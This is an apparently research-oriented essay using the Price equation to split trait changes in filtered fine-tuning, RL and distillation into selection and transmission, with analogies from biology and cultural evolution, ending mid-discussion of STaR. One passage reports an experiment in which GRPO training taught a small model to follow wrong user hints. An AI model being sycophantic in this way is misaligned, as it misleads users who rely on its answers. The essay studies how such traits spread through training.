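The filter doesn't use the identity of the teacher that wrote an output. Teacher B supplies more of the data only because more of its outputs are deferential, so the +1/60 doesn't show that the filter favors B itself. If we use a regression to predict acceptance from an output's own trait score and its teacher's average, the coefficients are 0.25 and 0, respectively. Biologists call this approach contextual analysis. Okasha has argued that it is an alternative to the Price equation, but Frank considers it an extension that adds a model of what causes fitness.

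Suppose instead that the filter is a language model that rates B's prose style higher and keeps 45% of A's outputs and 75% of B's, whether or not they are deferential. The kept set then contains 9 deferential outputs from A and 45 from B, or 54 out of 120. The average rises by 0.05, all of it through selection between teachers, and the regression puts all the weight on the teacher's average. A developer could stop this increase by taking equal numbers of outputs from the two teachers. With the original filter, doing so would remove less than a fifth of the increase.

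### If each teacher has its own student

The split also depends on what the developer does with the kept outputs. Suppose A's 55 kept outputs train one student and B's 65 train another, and each student exactly reproduces the average of its training data. The students' trait scores are then 0.273 and 0.692, which average 0.4825.

Each teacher now has one student, so if fitness is the number of students, the two teachers have equal fitness. B's ten extra outputs make its student's training set slightly larger but don't give B a second student. The covariance is therefore zero, and the whole change of about +0.0825 is transmission. The average also changes by less than the 0.10 in the shared data, so this is more than a relabeling.

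Frank describes a similar situation in group selection: if limited space or resources hold every group to about the same output, there is little selection among groups, and selection within them dominates. A developer can likewise limit how much each teacher contributes to shared data. Taking 50 kept outputs at random from each teacher would, on average, give a training set with a trait score of 0.4825, the same as the average of the two separate students.

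The total for separate students, 0.0825, is very close to the transmission term for the shared data, 0.0833, but they are different averages. In the shared data, B's larger rise counts for slightly more because B supplies more outputs. With separate students, the two rises count equally. Frank gives an alternative version of the Price equation that uses the unweighted average:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz)

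Here z′ is the average trait score of a member's descendants. For the shared data, this version gives a selection term of 0.0175 and a transmission term of 0.0825, so even the amount of transmission depends partly on the version of the equation.

According to Frank, Okasha strongly favors the unweighted version because it keeps fitness out of the transmission term. Frank thinks each version has its uses. He imagines very sick individuals that never reproduce but would pass on a strongly altered trait if they did. The unweighted average would count them even though they have no offspring. A teacher with only one accepted output out of 100 raises a milder form of this problem. That output might differ greatly from the teacher's average, and the unweighted version would give the difference the same weight as one based on another teacher's 65 accepted outputs.

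### Choosing among models

The model account is the natural one when a developer is choosing among models. Suppose a developer trains four students on the 60 kept outputs from the running example and changes only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training examples. The students' trait scores are 0.50, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.62, an average of 0.56. The developer releases the student that users rate highest, which happens to be the one at 0.62. In the model account, the step from the teacher to the four students has a transmission term of +0.16, and the step from the four students to the released model has a selection term of +0.06. The output account has no obvious place for the second step, because the developer is picking a model, not an output.

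Choosing a teacher works the same way. If the developer in the two-teacher example used only B's kept outputs, A's fitness would be zero. The selection term would be 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.20, and the filter's effect on B's outputs would make the transmission term +0.092. The choice of teacher would contribute about twice as much to the total change as the filter.

Some established training methods also have selection at this level. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* describes methods in which several agents learn separately, and the developer occasionally replaces a weak agent with a copy of a strong one. It compares this arrangement to group selection. Fast learning within each agent improves performance, and the slower replacement process determines which improved version starts the next round.

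The same paper distinguishes heritable learning, in which the next round starts from what an agent has learned, from nonheritable learning, in which it starts from the agent's original parameters. Its example of nonheritable learning is a simulation by Hinton and Nowlan, here in simplified form. Each individual inherits a string of 20 bits, and only one of about a million possible strings, the target, succeeds. During its lifetime, an individual tries random changes to its string. If it finds the target, it contributes more copies of the string it inherited to the next generation, not copies of the target. Individuals that inherit strings close to the target are more likely to find it, so selection can favor those strings even though descendants don't inherit the solution.

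Even in the model account, the filter's effect can count as selection if what the models learn isn't inherited. Suppose a developer fine-tunes several candidate models on filtered outputs, picks the one that improves most, then discards the fine-tuned versions and continues from the winner's original weights. The filter can affect which candidate wins but not the weights that are carried forward, so any effect it has belongs to the selection term.

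### What the transmission term can hide

In the more common case, where the student keeps what it has learned, the model account combines the filter's effect and the learning shift in a single number. The +0.16 in the running example could arise in very different ways. The filter might accept deferential outputs no more often than others, so that the kept outputs average 0.40, and fine-tuning might add all 0.16. Or the developer might use the earlier two-reviewer filter, whose kept outputs average 0.60, and fine-tuning might then lower the average by 0.04. In both cases the teacher is at 0.40, the student is at 0.56, and the transmission term is +0.16. The term also includes random differences between training runs, like those among the four students above.

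These possibilities call for different responses. If fine-tuning caused the whole rise, replacing the filter with one that is neutral about deference would not reduce it. In the case of the two reviewers, a neutral filter would lower the student's score to 0.36 if the learning shift stayed at −0.04, making the student less deferential than its teacher.

Frank found a related limit when he modeled microbes that compete for food within and between colonies. The balance between selection and transmission helped him interpret the result, but he had to calculate it by other methods. A developer who knows only the model account's two terms can describe the change correctly, but can't work out from them what a different filter would do. To separate the filter's effect from the learning shift, the developer also needs the average trait score of the kept outputs, which is available before training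 begins.

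## How have biologists and students of culture classified similar steps?

Biologists face a similar classification problem with meiotic drive. An organism with two different versions of a gene normally passes each to about half of its successful gametes, the eggs or sperm that form offspring. In meiotic drive, one version gets into more than half, so it might reach 60%. The extra 10 percentage points can be classified as selection or transmission bias, depending on whether we count gametes or organisms.

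### Meiotic drive

Okasha and Otsuka (2020), in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, use organisms as the units they count. An organism's trait score is the gene's frequency within it, and its fitness is the number of successful gametes it produces. The carrier above has a trait score of 0.5, and the gene's frequency among its successful gametes is 0.6, so the transmission bias is +0.1. Okasha and Otsuka list drive, which they also call gametic selection, as a source of transmission bias alongside mutation and random drift.

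Some driving genes work by disabling sperm that lack them, which counts as selection if the population is made up of gametes. Suppose a male produces 900 sperm, 450 with the driving gene and 450 without, and the gene disables 150 of the sperm without it. Of the 750 that remain, 450 carry the gene, so its frequency rises from 50% to 60%. If the 900 sperm are the population and fitness is survival, the selection term is +0.1. The transmission term is zero because the surviving sperm carry the same genes as before.

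The filter in the running example passes deferential outputs 1.5 times as often as the others, just as sperm with the driving gene survive 1.5 times as often as sperm without it. If the teacher were deferential half the time, 60% of the kept outputs would be deferential. Counting models is like counting organisms, and counting outputs is like counting sperm. In the nested equation, drive is selection within a group of gametes. The comparison isn't perfect, since a driving gene causes its own advantage and a deferential output doesn't, but neither way of counting depends on that difference.

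The result also depends on the timing of the first count. A biologist who began with the 750 surviving sperm would find the gene already at 60% and see no drive. Likewise, a developer who compares only the kept outputs with the student's outputs will find the learning shift but miss the filter.

Drive also complicates the idea that the two terms measure two separate causes. Driving genes often make their carriers less viable. Suppose half of a population carries one copy of a driving gene and half carries none, and carriers leave 8 successful gametes each while the others leave 12. The selection term is −0.05 and the transmission term is +0.04, so the gene's frequency falls from 0.25 to 0.24.

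Okasha and Otsuka ask what would have happened without each cause. Without drive, the frequency would have fallen by 0.05 instead of 0.01, so drive made a difference of +0.04. If carriers and non-carriers had left equal numbers of gametes, drive would have raised the frequency by 0.05, so selection made a difference of −0.06. The two differences add up to −0.02, twice the actual change. They overlap because the carriers' low fitness both reduces their share of the next generation and leaves drive fewer gametes to affect. The two-teacher example has the same kind of overlap, but it is smaller than 0.001.

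Even the comparison with a world without selection needs a causal assumption. Okasha and Otsuka assume that changing an organism's fitness would not change its genes or transmission bias. They consider this realistic in biology, but argue that it can't be justified from the Price equation alone.

### Genetic algorithms

Genetic algorithms are computer programs that search for good solutions by imitating evolution. In *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, Altenberg (1995) uses Price's result to work out when such a search succeeds. The standard algorithm repeats selection, random mating and the production of offspring. Altenberg represents the last step by a transmission function, which gives the probability that two particular parents will produce a particular offspring through recombination and mutation. Selecting the parents is therefore separate from altering what they pass on. In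 training on filtered outputs, the filter corresponds to selecting the parents, and fine-tuning corresponds loosely to transmission.

Altenberg notes that "fitness" changed meaning when it moved from biology to computing, where it came to mean the objective function, the score that a program is designed to increase. He keeps the biological meaning, so for a filter the reward is the objective function and the acceptance probability is the fitness. The two can differ a good deal. In a tournament, where the best candidate wins, and in best-of-*n*, a candidate's fitness depends on its rivals as well as its own score. Altenberg's results still apply to such cases because each result covers a single generation, with the population as it stands.

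His main argument is that strong selection doesn't guarantee a good search. In a needle-in-a-haystack problem, one solution, the needle, is excellent and all the others, the hay, are equally poor. Once a genetic algorithm has found the needle, selection makes it more common. But recombining the needle with other solutions mostly produces more hay, so the new candidates are no better than before. For a genetic algorithm to beat random search, the fitness of parents has to correlate with the quality of their offspring.

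A filter could fail in the same way. If it keeps the only correct proof in a thousand attempts, the selection term for correctness may be large relative to the teacher's success rate, but the student may be unable to write another correct proof.

Altenberg also divides the total change into three parts: the covariance of fitness with the parents' own traits, the average change that the operators would cause without selection, and the covariance of fitness with that change. In the drive example, the parts are −0.05, +0.05 and −0.01. Okasha and Otsuka use the same division. The last part is the overlap that made their two differences add up to the wrong total.

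Fine-tuning has no exact counterpart to the transmission function. A genetic algorithm can assign a set of probable offspring to each pair of parents, regardless of the rest of the population. A student model's behavior depends on the whole training set, so the effect of one kept output may change when the developer adds or removes others.

### Choosing and altering in human culture

In genetics, the transmission term is usually close to zero because DNA copying is accurate and mutations don't tend to favor what the organism needs. So when a trait changes steadily in a useful direction, biologists can usually attribute the change to selection. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that this inference is unsafe for culture, because people often alter what they learn, and do so in consistent directions.

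Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each new singer learned from five singers in the previous generation, and a singer's fitness was the number of learners he or she attracted. The trait was the entropy of the singer's songs, meaning how hard it is to predict the next note. Low-entropy songs are easier to remember and sing. He ran the simulation under three sets of assumptions:

| Who attracts more learners | What learners do to the songs | Selection term | Transmission term |
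|---|---|---|---|
| Singers with low-entropy songs | Keep the entropy the same, on average | Negative | About zero |
| Nobody in particular | Lower the entropy slightly | About zero | Negative |
| Singers with high-entropy songs, who have more prestige | Lower the entropy by more than selection raises it | Positive | Negative, and larger |

Entropy fell steadily in every case, and the three graphs of average entropy look almost identical. Where high-entropy singers attracted more learners, selection worked against the trend throughout. A steady rise in deference from one model to the next is just as ambiguous. The filter might pass deferential outputs less often than others while fine-tuning adds more deference than the filter removes.

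Experiments can isolate one process by preventing the other. Nettle describes a study by MacCallum in which the public chose among computer-generated tunes, which allowed selection but no average transmission bias. An experiment by Ravignani and Delgado allowed transmission bias but no selection. Both experiments produced sustained change toward features that recur in human music.

In a transmission chain, each participant receives a story and reproduces it for the next. Each person has exactly one descendant, so fitness cannot vary. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, points out that most experiments of this design can detect only alteration, and that finding it there doesn't show that it dominates outside the laboratory. The model account has the same limitation when each teacher has a single student.

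In research on culture, a context bias is a preference for copying certain people, such as the old, the successful or the prestigious. A content bias is a preference for certain kinds of material, such as emotionally striking stories or effective tools. Guided variation, a term from Boyd and Richerson's models of the 1980s, occurs when people improve a practice through their own trial and error and others copy the improved version without any preference of their own. Cultural attraction is broader and covers any tendency for people's alterations to converge on similar forms, whether or not those forms are improvements.

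*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (2015) gives an example of attraction from a study by Mesoudi and Whiten, who passed descriptions of everyday events along chains of people. Details such as opening a door and taking a seat tended to merge into the statement that someone went to a restaurant, which was not in the original description.

"Transmission bias" can mean something different in research on culture than it does in the Price equation. Mesoudi classifies context and content biases as cultural selection, and guided variation and attraction as biased transformation. But he notes that Boyd and Richerson prefer the term "transmission bias" for what he calls selection. *Culture without copying or selection* (2021) also uses "transmission biases" for preferences about what to pass on, and explains that they act as a selection process. A researcher on culture could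 therefore call a filter a transmission bias and still place it in the selection term.

### Which of these does a filter resemble?

A filter that accepts or rejects finished outputs is closest to a content bias, because it makes some outputs more likely to reach the student based on their features, without changing their text. Unlike a human learner, the student doesn't choose the outputs itself, but Price's definition of selection doesn't require the chooser to be the learner. Choosing a teacher because it scores well on benchmarks is closer to a context bias.

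The boundary between content and context isn't always clear. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, questions whether this distinction is always the best way to describe how culture and cognition interact. The filter in the earlier example, which preferred teacher B's prose style, could be described as preferring a kind of text or a particular source. Either way, it is selection if the population consists of outputs.

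Suppose instead that a reviewer keeps all 100 of the teacher's answers but rewrites 10 of the 60 non-deferential ones to make them deferential. The training set then has 50 deferential answers out of 100, so its average trait score is 0.50, the same as with the filter. Every original answer has one descendant, so the selection term is zero and the +0.10 is transmission. To prevent this rise, the developer would have to change the rewriting instead of the filter. If the developer first counts the answers after the rewriting, neither term will include the rewriting's effect.

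The same preference can contribute to either the selection term or the transmission term. Mesoudi points out that people's preference for high payoffs can lead them to copy whoever is doing well, which is selection, or to improve their own practice by trial and error, which is transformation. A developer could likewise use one reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, or to guide a model in revising a single answer until its score is high enough. If the original answers are the starting population, picking contributes to the selection term and revising to the transmission term. We therefore can't tell which term a reward model's effect will be in just from knowing that it favors deference.

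Masking steps within a run, as Slinko and colleagues did, can be either selection or transmission bias, depending on what counts as the population. If the population is whole runs, a masked run still reaches the student, but the student does not learn to reproduce the masked steps. This is a change within a member of the population, so it is transmission bias. If the population is single steps, the masked steps have a fitness of zero, so masking is selection.

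Mesoudi's simulations suggest a possible test for distinguishing selection from biased transformation by their effects. Each simulated person copied either the highest-scoring member of the previous generation or someone at random, and might then alter the trait. Selection worked faster in larger populations, which offer more variation to choose from, whereas the speed of biased transformation didn't depend on population size. Copying the highest scorer is much like best-of-*n*, which also gets stronger as *n* grows. But the test would misclassify a threshold filter as biased transformation. Drawing more outputs gives a developer more training data, but each output's acceptance probability stays the same, and so does the expected selection term.

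Mesoudi also warns that the transmission term can reflect changes in the environment, such as the lightning strikes Frank mentions. Suppose the trait is an output's chance of passing the filter, and the developer makes the filter stricter for the next round. The average chance of passing can then fall even if the student writes exactly as its teacher did, and the transmission term includes that fall.

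### What counts as a cultural descendant?

Whether they are classifying drive, a genetic algorithm or a song tradition, researchers first decide what to count and when to take the two counts. Most then treat picking among unchanged units as selection and changing the units as transmission. They disagree more about fitness, especially when descendants learn from their ancestors instead of growing from them.

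Nettle counts learners, whereas El Mouden and colleagues, who adapted the Price equation to culture in 2014, define fitness by influence. Lewens (2024) explains in *Cultural selection* that they treat one person as another's cultural ancestor if the first person's trait influenced the second's. A person's cultural fitness then depends on both how many people learn from them and how much they influence those learners' traits.

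Lewens objects that this mixes how much an ancestor produces with how closely the products resemble it, which Price kept separate. He illustrates Price's view with *Pictures at an Exhibition*, a suite of short pieces inspired by 11 of about 400 works by Musorgsky's friend Victor Hartman. Price proposed measuring a picture's contribution by the number of bars of music it led to. One could then test whether Musorgsky favored sad pictures without asking whether the music is sad.

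To calculate a transmission term as well, one must measure the trait in both ancestors and descendants. Lewens cites Okasha's *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006) for the point that the two need not be the same type of thing if the trait can be measured in both. An output can therefore be the ancestor of a model if both have a deference score.

In culture, it can be hard to say which descendants an ancestor has produced without looking at resemblance. Lewens imagines an inventor, Oswald, whose clumsy gadget gets a lot of attention. People who see it decide they can do better, and they all build something resembling a good gadget by Simon, whom nobody has noticed. If everyone who reacted to Oswald counts as his descendant, he has very high fitness and an enormous transmission bias. If only imitators count, his fitness is low, but fitness now depends partly on resemblance, which the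 transmission bias term was supposed to measure.

Filtering avoids this dilemma because we can count the 60 kept outputs before the student exists, so the count can't depend on whether the student comes to resemble them. A developer can record which outputs passed, which is an advantage over most cultural data. Nettle thinks cultural fitness is often hard to measure and may sometimes be undefined.

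The same difficulty arises when we trace the student's own outputs. Nettle considers treating renditions of a song, instead of singers, as the population, just as the output account treats outputs as the population. He says this works if each rendition derives from a few earlier ones. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, he says it is no longer useful to speak of ancestors if a large share of the earlier renditions influence every new one. Fine-tuning has this problem because it blends its training examples, but the step from written to kept outputs doesn't.

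Resemblance can also occur without copying. In another of Lewens's examples, the followers of successful bakers come to use their heroes' technique. They might have copied every movement from videos, or they might have been talented bakers who admired other talented bakers and worked out the same technique for themselves. The Price equation gives the same selection term in both cases, but Lewens doubts that the second is really selection. A technique that bakers easily rediscover is a cultural attractor, so attraction can make descendants resemble their ancestors as well as differ from them.

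A student model could produce a similar false positive. Suppose the student comes from a different model family, already defers 50% of the time, and learns nothing about deference from the 60 kept outputs. The student's average matches that of the kept outputs, so the learning shift is zero and the whole difference from the teacher counts as selection by the filter in the output account. Under El Mouden and colleagues' definition, the kept outputs would have had no cultural fitness with respect to deference, because they did not influence how often the student defers.

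## Should fitness be the filter's verdict or the change in probability after training?

In the output account, an output's fitness depends only on the filter, so a deferential answer has the same fitness whether or not the student learns to write more answers like it. In the alternative, the probability-ratio account, an output's fitness is the model's probability of writing it after training divided by that probability before training. This account puts the running example's whole 0.16-point rise in deference into the selection term.

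### The probability-ratio account

Soubki and colleagues derived this version of the Price equation to study how reinforcement learning changes traits that the reward ignores. Their population is every pair of a prompt and an output that the model could write, with each pair counted in proportion to its probability. For a single prompt, let P(y) be the probability that the model writes output *y* before training, and P′(y) the probability afterwards. The output's fitness is

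w(y) = P′(y)/P(y)

Mean fitness is 1 as long as the original model could have written, however rarely, anything the trained model can write. Weighting each ratio by P(y) and adding them up then gives the sum of the new probabilities, which is 1. Language models normally give every possible text some probability, but the condition can fail if the sampling settings cut off unlikely words. Soubki and colleagues sampled without a cutoff.

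Let z be an output's trait score before training and Δz the change in the score of the same text afterwards. Because mean fitness is 1, the Price equation with this fitness needs no division:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

An output's descendant is now the same text, written by the trained model, so we no longer have to match that model's outputs to training examples.

This choice also explains why the transmission term is zero for a trait like deference. If a grader marks an answer as deferential, it counts as deferential no matter which version of the model wrote it, so Δz is zero for every output as long as the grader doesn't change.

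In the running example, suppose the student started as a copy of the teacher. Deferential outputs rose from 40% to 56% of the model's outputs, so their average fitness is 0.56/0.40 = 1.4. The others fell from 60% to 44%, so their average fitness is 0.733. Individual outputs within each group may have gained or lost more than this, but for a trait that an output either has or lacks, only the group averages affect the covariance. E(wz) is 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56, and subtracting the original 0.40 gives a selection term of +0.16.

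| | Population | Fitness | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output account | Outputs | Acceptance by the filter | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Model account | Models | Training data or students supplied | 0 | +0.16 |
| Probability-ratio account | Outputs | Probability after training divided by probability before | +0.16 | 0 |

The model account and the probability-ratio account both combine the filter's effect with the learning shift, but they put the total in opposite terms.

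If the teacher and student are different models, we also have to decide whose probability goes in the denominator. In the earlier example, the student from another model family already deferred 50% of the time and learned nothing about deference from the kept outputs. Dividing its probabilities after training by its probabilities before training gives both kinds of output an average fitness of 1, so the selection term is zero, as it should be if training had no effect. Dividing by the teacher's probabilities gives deferential outputs a fitness of 1.25, and the selection term is again a spurious +0.10.

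### A test with misleading hints

Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes answers above the average more probable and those below it less probable, so failures that a filter would discard also affect training.

In the first test on a language model, they trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer arithmetic questions with four options. Except in a control condition, each training prompt included a hint, such as a user's guess that the answer was B. The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They ran each of the six conditions with three random seeds, for a total of 18 runs of 100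 updates each.

They measured sycophancy on 512 other questions, each shown to the model with two different wrong hints. The score is how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint recommended it than when the hint recommended a different one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and a model that always copies them scores 1.

Models trained on hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other conditions, the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. This is roughly what one would expect from the rewards. With four options, copying a hint earns no more than guessing if the hint is right 25% of the time, and twice as much if it is right half the time.

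To estimate the selection term, the researchers sampled answers before each update and calculated how much more or less probable the update had made them. They summed the covariances over all 100 updates and compared the total with the change in sycophancy, which they measured on separate samples. Averaged over the seeds, the final estimates were within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

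The Price equation is an identity, so the two numbers would have to match with unlimited samples, which makes their close agreement less surprising. The experiment shows that about a thousand answers per prompt version at each update are enough to keep the accumulated error small. It could not have disproved the equation, and it doesn't show that selection by the reward explains the change better than some other process would.

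Every hint in the evaluation was wrong, so a filter for correct answers would have rejected every answer that followed one, and the selection term in the output account would have reduced sycophancy. The probability of following a wrong hint rose anyway, presumably because the model had learned to follow hints on the training questions, where the hints were often right, and kept doing so on the evaluation questions. Unlike the filter's verdicts on the evaluation answers, the ratios include the effect of that generalization.

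### Traits read from inside the model

The transmission term can become nonzero again if the trait is something inside the model. When a language model processes or generates a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. A researcher might look for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to deference and use its strength as the trait score. Training can then change the score of an unchanged text, because the trained model may compute different activations for it.

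Soubki and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-2B-Base, which they trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks activations into thousands of features. Before training, they chose 15 features at layer 12. Five correlated positively with correct answers, five correlated negatively, and five were controls with almost no correlation. They didn't try to work out what the features represent.

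They first trained only the layers after layer 12, so a given text produced the same activations at layer 12 throughout training, and the transmission term was zero. For the ten features that correlated with correctness, the correlation between the estimated and measured changes was 0.98, and the slope was 1.02, where 1 would mean that the estimates had the right size on average. The features generally moved in the direction that their initial correlation suggested, but they leveled off after about three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving.

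The researchers then repeated the experiment with all layers trainable. The transmission term was on average 55.2% as large as the measured change for the five features that had correlated positively with correctness, and 2.1% as large for the five that had correlated negatively. The same training procedure can therefore change some features mostly by making different texts more likely, and others largely by changing how the model processes a given text.

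Over the first three updates of one run, selection raised one feature's average activation by about 0.10 and transmission lowered it by about 0.15. Texts that activated the feature became more common, but the same texts activated it less strongly. The average fell by about 0.05, which on its own would suggest that training had selected against the feature. The other two runs had the same pattern.

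Comparing checkpoints three updates apart made these estimates much less precise. A few outputs had very large probability ratios, so the 512 sampled outputs were only as informative as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. The researchers checked the result by sampling new outputs from the model before and after the three updates and scoring them directly. This confirmed the signs for that feature in all three runs, but some of the other estimates changed noticeably, and the selection term for one control feature changed sign in one run.

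A developer could run into the same problem with filtered fine-tuning, which often involves hundreds or thousands of updates. Ratios between the original model and the final student may vary too much to be useful, so comparing checkpoints that are close together would be safer. For a trait fixed by the text, the selection term equals the total change, so the developer can more simply sample from the student and subtract the original model's average from the student's. The ratios are mainly useful for finding out which outputs became more likely.

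### Does this apply to filtered fine-tuning?

None of these runs used a filter followed by fine-tuning, so applying the results to that procedure is an inference. The equation carries over easily because it uses only the probabilities before and after an update, whatever the update was, but the size of the change may not carry over.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the two methods are related. Let *a* be 1 for an output that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails. Reinforcement learning with this reward tries to maximize the share of the student's outputs that pass. That share can be written as an average over the teacher's outputs:

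Σ P′(y)a(y) = Σ P(y)w(y)a(y) = E(wa)

Here *w* is the same probability ratio that Soubki and colleagues use as fitness. Qin and Springenberg then used the fact that any positive number *w* is at least 1 + ln w, which gives

E(wa) ≥ E(a) + E(a ln w)

The logarithm of *w* is ln P′(y) − ln P(y), and training affects only the first term. Maximizing the right side therefore means making the kept outputs as probable as possible, which is what fine-tuning on filtered data does. So filtered fine-tuning maximizes a lower bound on the quantity that reinforcement learning maximizes directly.

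The bound is exact when a ratio w is 1 and loosens as the student moves away from the teacher. When w is 1.4, 1 + ln w is 1.34, but when w is 3, it is only 2.10. The methods can therefore start by moving the student in much the same direction and still produce different final models.

Qin and Springenberg give a toy problem in which a model chooses between two levers. A left pull passes the filter half the time, and a right pull always passes. The teacher chooses each lever equally often, so two-thirds of the kept choices are right pulls. A student that reproduces this proportion passes 5/6 of the time, up from 3/4 for the teacher. The best policy under reinforcement learning is to always pull right.

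| | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance probability | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Relative fitness according to the filter | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Probability ratio after filtered fine-tuning | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Probability ratio at the reinforcement-learning optimum | 0 | 2.00 |

After filtered fine-tuning, the probability ratios equal the fitness the filter assigned. The output account and the probability-ratio account agree because the student has copied its data exactly, so there is no learning shift. They disagree at the reinforcement-learning optimum, where the share of right pulls rises by 1/2. In the probability-ratio account the whole rise is selection, but the filter's verdicts explain only 1/6.

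The hint experiment would probably come out differently with a filter for the same reason. A model that guesses evenly among the four options would match the hint 25% of the time. If the hint is right on half the questions, 50% of the correct guesses that a filter keeps would match it. A student that reproduced this data after one round would follow half of the hints, whereas GRPO produced models that followed nearly all of them. We can expect a filter to carry unintended traits along too, but we can't use the amounts in Soubki and colleagues' experiments to estimate how much.

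The difference comes from the discarded failures. In the toy problem, the kept data show that right pulls are more common among successes, but not that left pulls often fail. Qin and Springenberg recover some of the missing information by weighting each kept output by a smoothed or limited version of the probability ratio, so that outputs whose probability has already risen during training count more. In the toy problem, this is enough to make the student always pull right.

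They also tried it on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions that other researchers had selected for quality and diversity. The model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a math competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a difference of only three problems out of 30. It also scored higher on a set of science questions, 64.1% against 60.6%.

In this experiment, one of Google's Gemini models wrote the solutions. Qin and Springenberg had no access to its weights, so they could not calculate the probability it assigned to each solution and used the untrained student's probabilities instead. The same difficulty affects any use of probability ratios with an outside teacher. A developer can always record which outputs passed a filter, but may not be able to obtain both probabilities in the ratio.

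*On the Generalization of SFT* argues that ordinary fine-tuning, unlike reinforcement learning, implicitly rewards outputs in a way that may limit how well a model generalizes. It proposes scaling each token's contribution to training by the probability the model gives that token. According to *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, this correction amounts to maximizing a tighter bound on the reinforcement-learning objective, but it makes training unstable on some tasks. Two developers with identical filters could therefore get different learning shifts if they used different training methods.

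### What the probability ratio combines

The main advantage of the probability-ratio account is that it works for any change to a model, even one that involves no filter. It covers training with penalties, training on text written by people, and training on outputs that a reviewer has edited. This generality is also its main weakness for classifying a filter. If a developer altered a model's weights at random and deference happened to rise from 40% to 56%, the average ratios would again be 1.4 and 0.733, and the selection term would be +0.16.

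Price's definition of selection seems to allow fitness to be the change in probability after training, since the amounts of different outputs change in relation to a property. But the whole training process then does the selecting, so one could object that this isn't selection in any useful sense. We can't tell from a selection term of +0.16 whether the filter favored deference, just as we can't tell from the model account's transmission term.

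In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank separates some of the quantities that the probability ratio combines. He divides a change in a model's parameters into a force, which pushes toward better performance; a metric, which scales the effect of the force; a bias; and random noise. The force and the metric come from the selection term. The force is the slope of the best-fitting straight line that predicts fitness from the trait, and the metric is the variance of the trait. Their product is the covariance between fitness and the trait.

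The same calculation works for deference in the running example. The metric is the variance, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, in both the output account and the probability-ratio account. In the output account, relative fitness is 1.25 for deferential outputs and 0.833 for the others, so the force is 1.25 − 0.833 = 0.417. In the probability-ratio account, the force is 1.4 − 0.733 = 0.667. Multiplying each force by 0.24 gives selection terms of 0.10 and 0.16, which differ only because the forces do.

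Frank's bias comes from the transmission term and includes changes that aren't driven by how well different parameter values currently perform. With momentum, for example, a training program carries part of each update into the next, so a parameter can keep moving after the data have stopped driving the change. Frank counts this as bias because it changes the parameters directly. But if momentum makes a model more deferential, its effect on deference is selection under the probability-ratio account, because deferential texts have become more probable. Frank's division could help a developer separate the data's effect on the parameters from the training program's, but there is no simple formula for converting a change in billions of parameters into a change in deference.

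Frank also distinguishes between describing a change and deducing one. A description starts from the old and new frequencies and defines fitness as the ratio between them, a definition he calls tautological. A deduction calculates the new frequencies from the old ones and a rule. The probability ratio is a description, while the filter's verdict is a rule from which a developer can calculate the composition of the training data before training. Frank notes that fitness matches performance only if no other force affects the frequencies. For a filter, the corresponding condition is that the student reproduces the proportions in the kept data.

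The choice of measure therefore depends largely on its purpose. A developer deciding whether to adopt a filter has to use its verdicts, because the student's probabilities don't exist yet. Soubki and colleagues say that their method is a way of accounting for changes, and that forecasting would need further assumptions about how the model and its traits evolve. A developer who wants to know how much a finished student has changed can use the probability ratio or measure the student directly.

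With both measures, the developer can also separate the filter from the learning shift. For any group of outputs, the probability ratio is the relative fitness that the filter assigned, multiplied by the group's share of the student's outputs divided by its share of the kept outputs:

| | Relative fitness from the filter | Student's share divided by kept share | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
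| Deferential outputs | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.40 |
| Other outputs | 0.833 | 0.88 | 0.733 |

The first column produces the +0.10 and the second produces the +0.06. This multiplication follows from the definitions, but it can fail for individual texts. If a fixed rule always rejects a certain answer, the answer never appears in the kept set and its relative fitness is zero. The student may still write it occasionally, and in that case its probability ratio is above zero, which is impossible to get by multiplying zero by a second factor.

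## Which term gets the credit in STaR and expert iteration?

STaR and expert iteration both train a model on improved versions of its own outputs. STaR filters the outputs, but also has the model write new ones for the questions it failed. Expert iteration uses a search program to find better moves than the model's own, then trains the model to imitate the search. Some of the training data is therefore unlike anything the model would normally produce, so some steps may not be selection, even when outputs are the population.

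### STaR step by step

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted a model to learn to write out its reasoning without needing thousands of human examples. They started with questions whose answers were known and about ten worked examples of reasoning, or rationales. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model, prompted with the worked examples, writes a rationale and an answer for each question.
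2. A filter keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes another rationale. If this one ends in the correct answer, it joins the training data with the hint removed from its prompt.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model, not the latest one, on both sets of rationales. The resulting model writes the rationales for the next round.

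The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. CommonsenseQA consists of everyday questions with five answer options.

| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers without rationales | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without the hint step | 68.8% | 10.1% |
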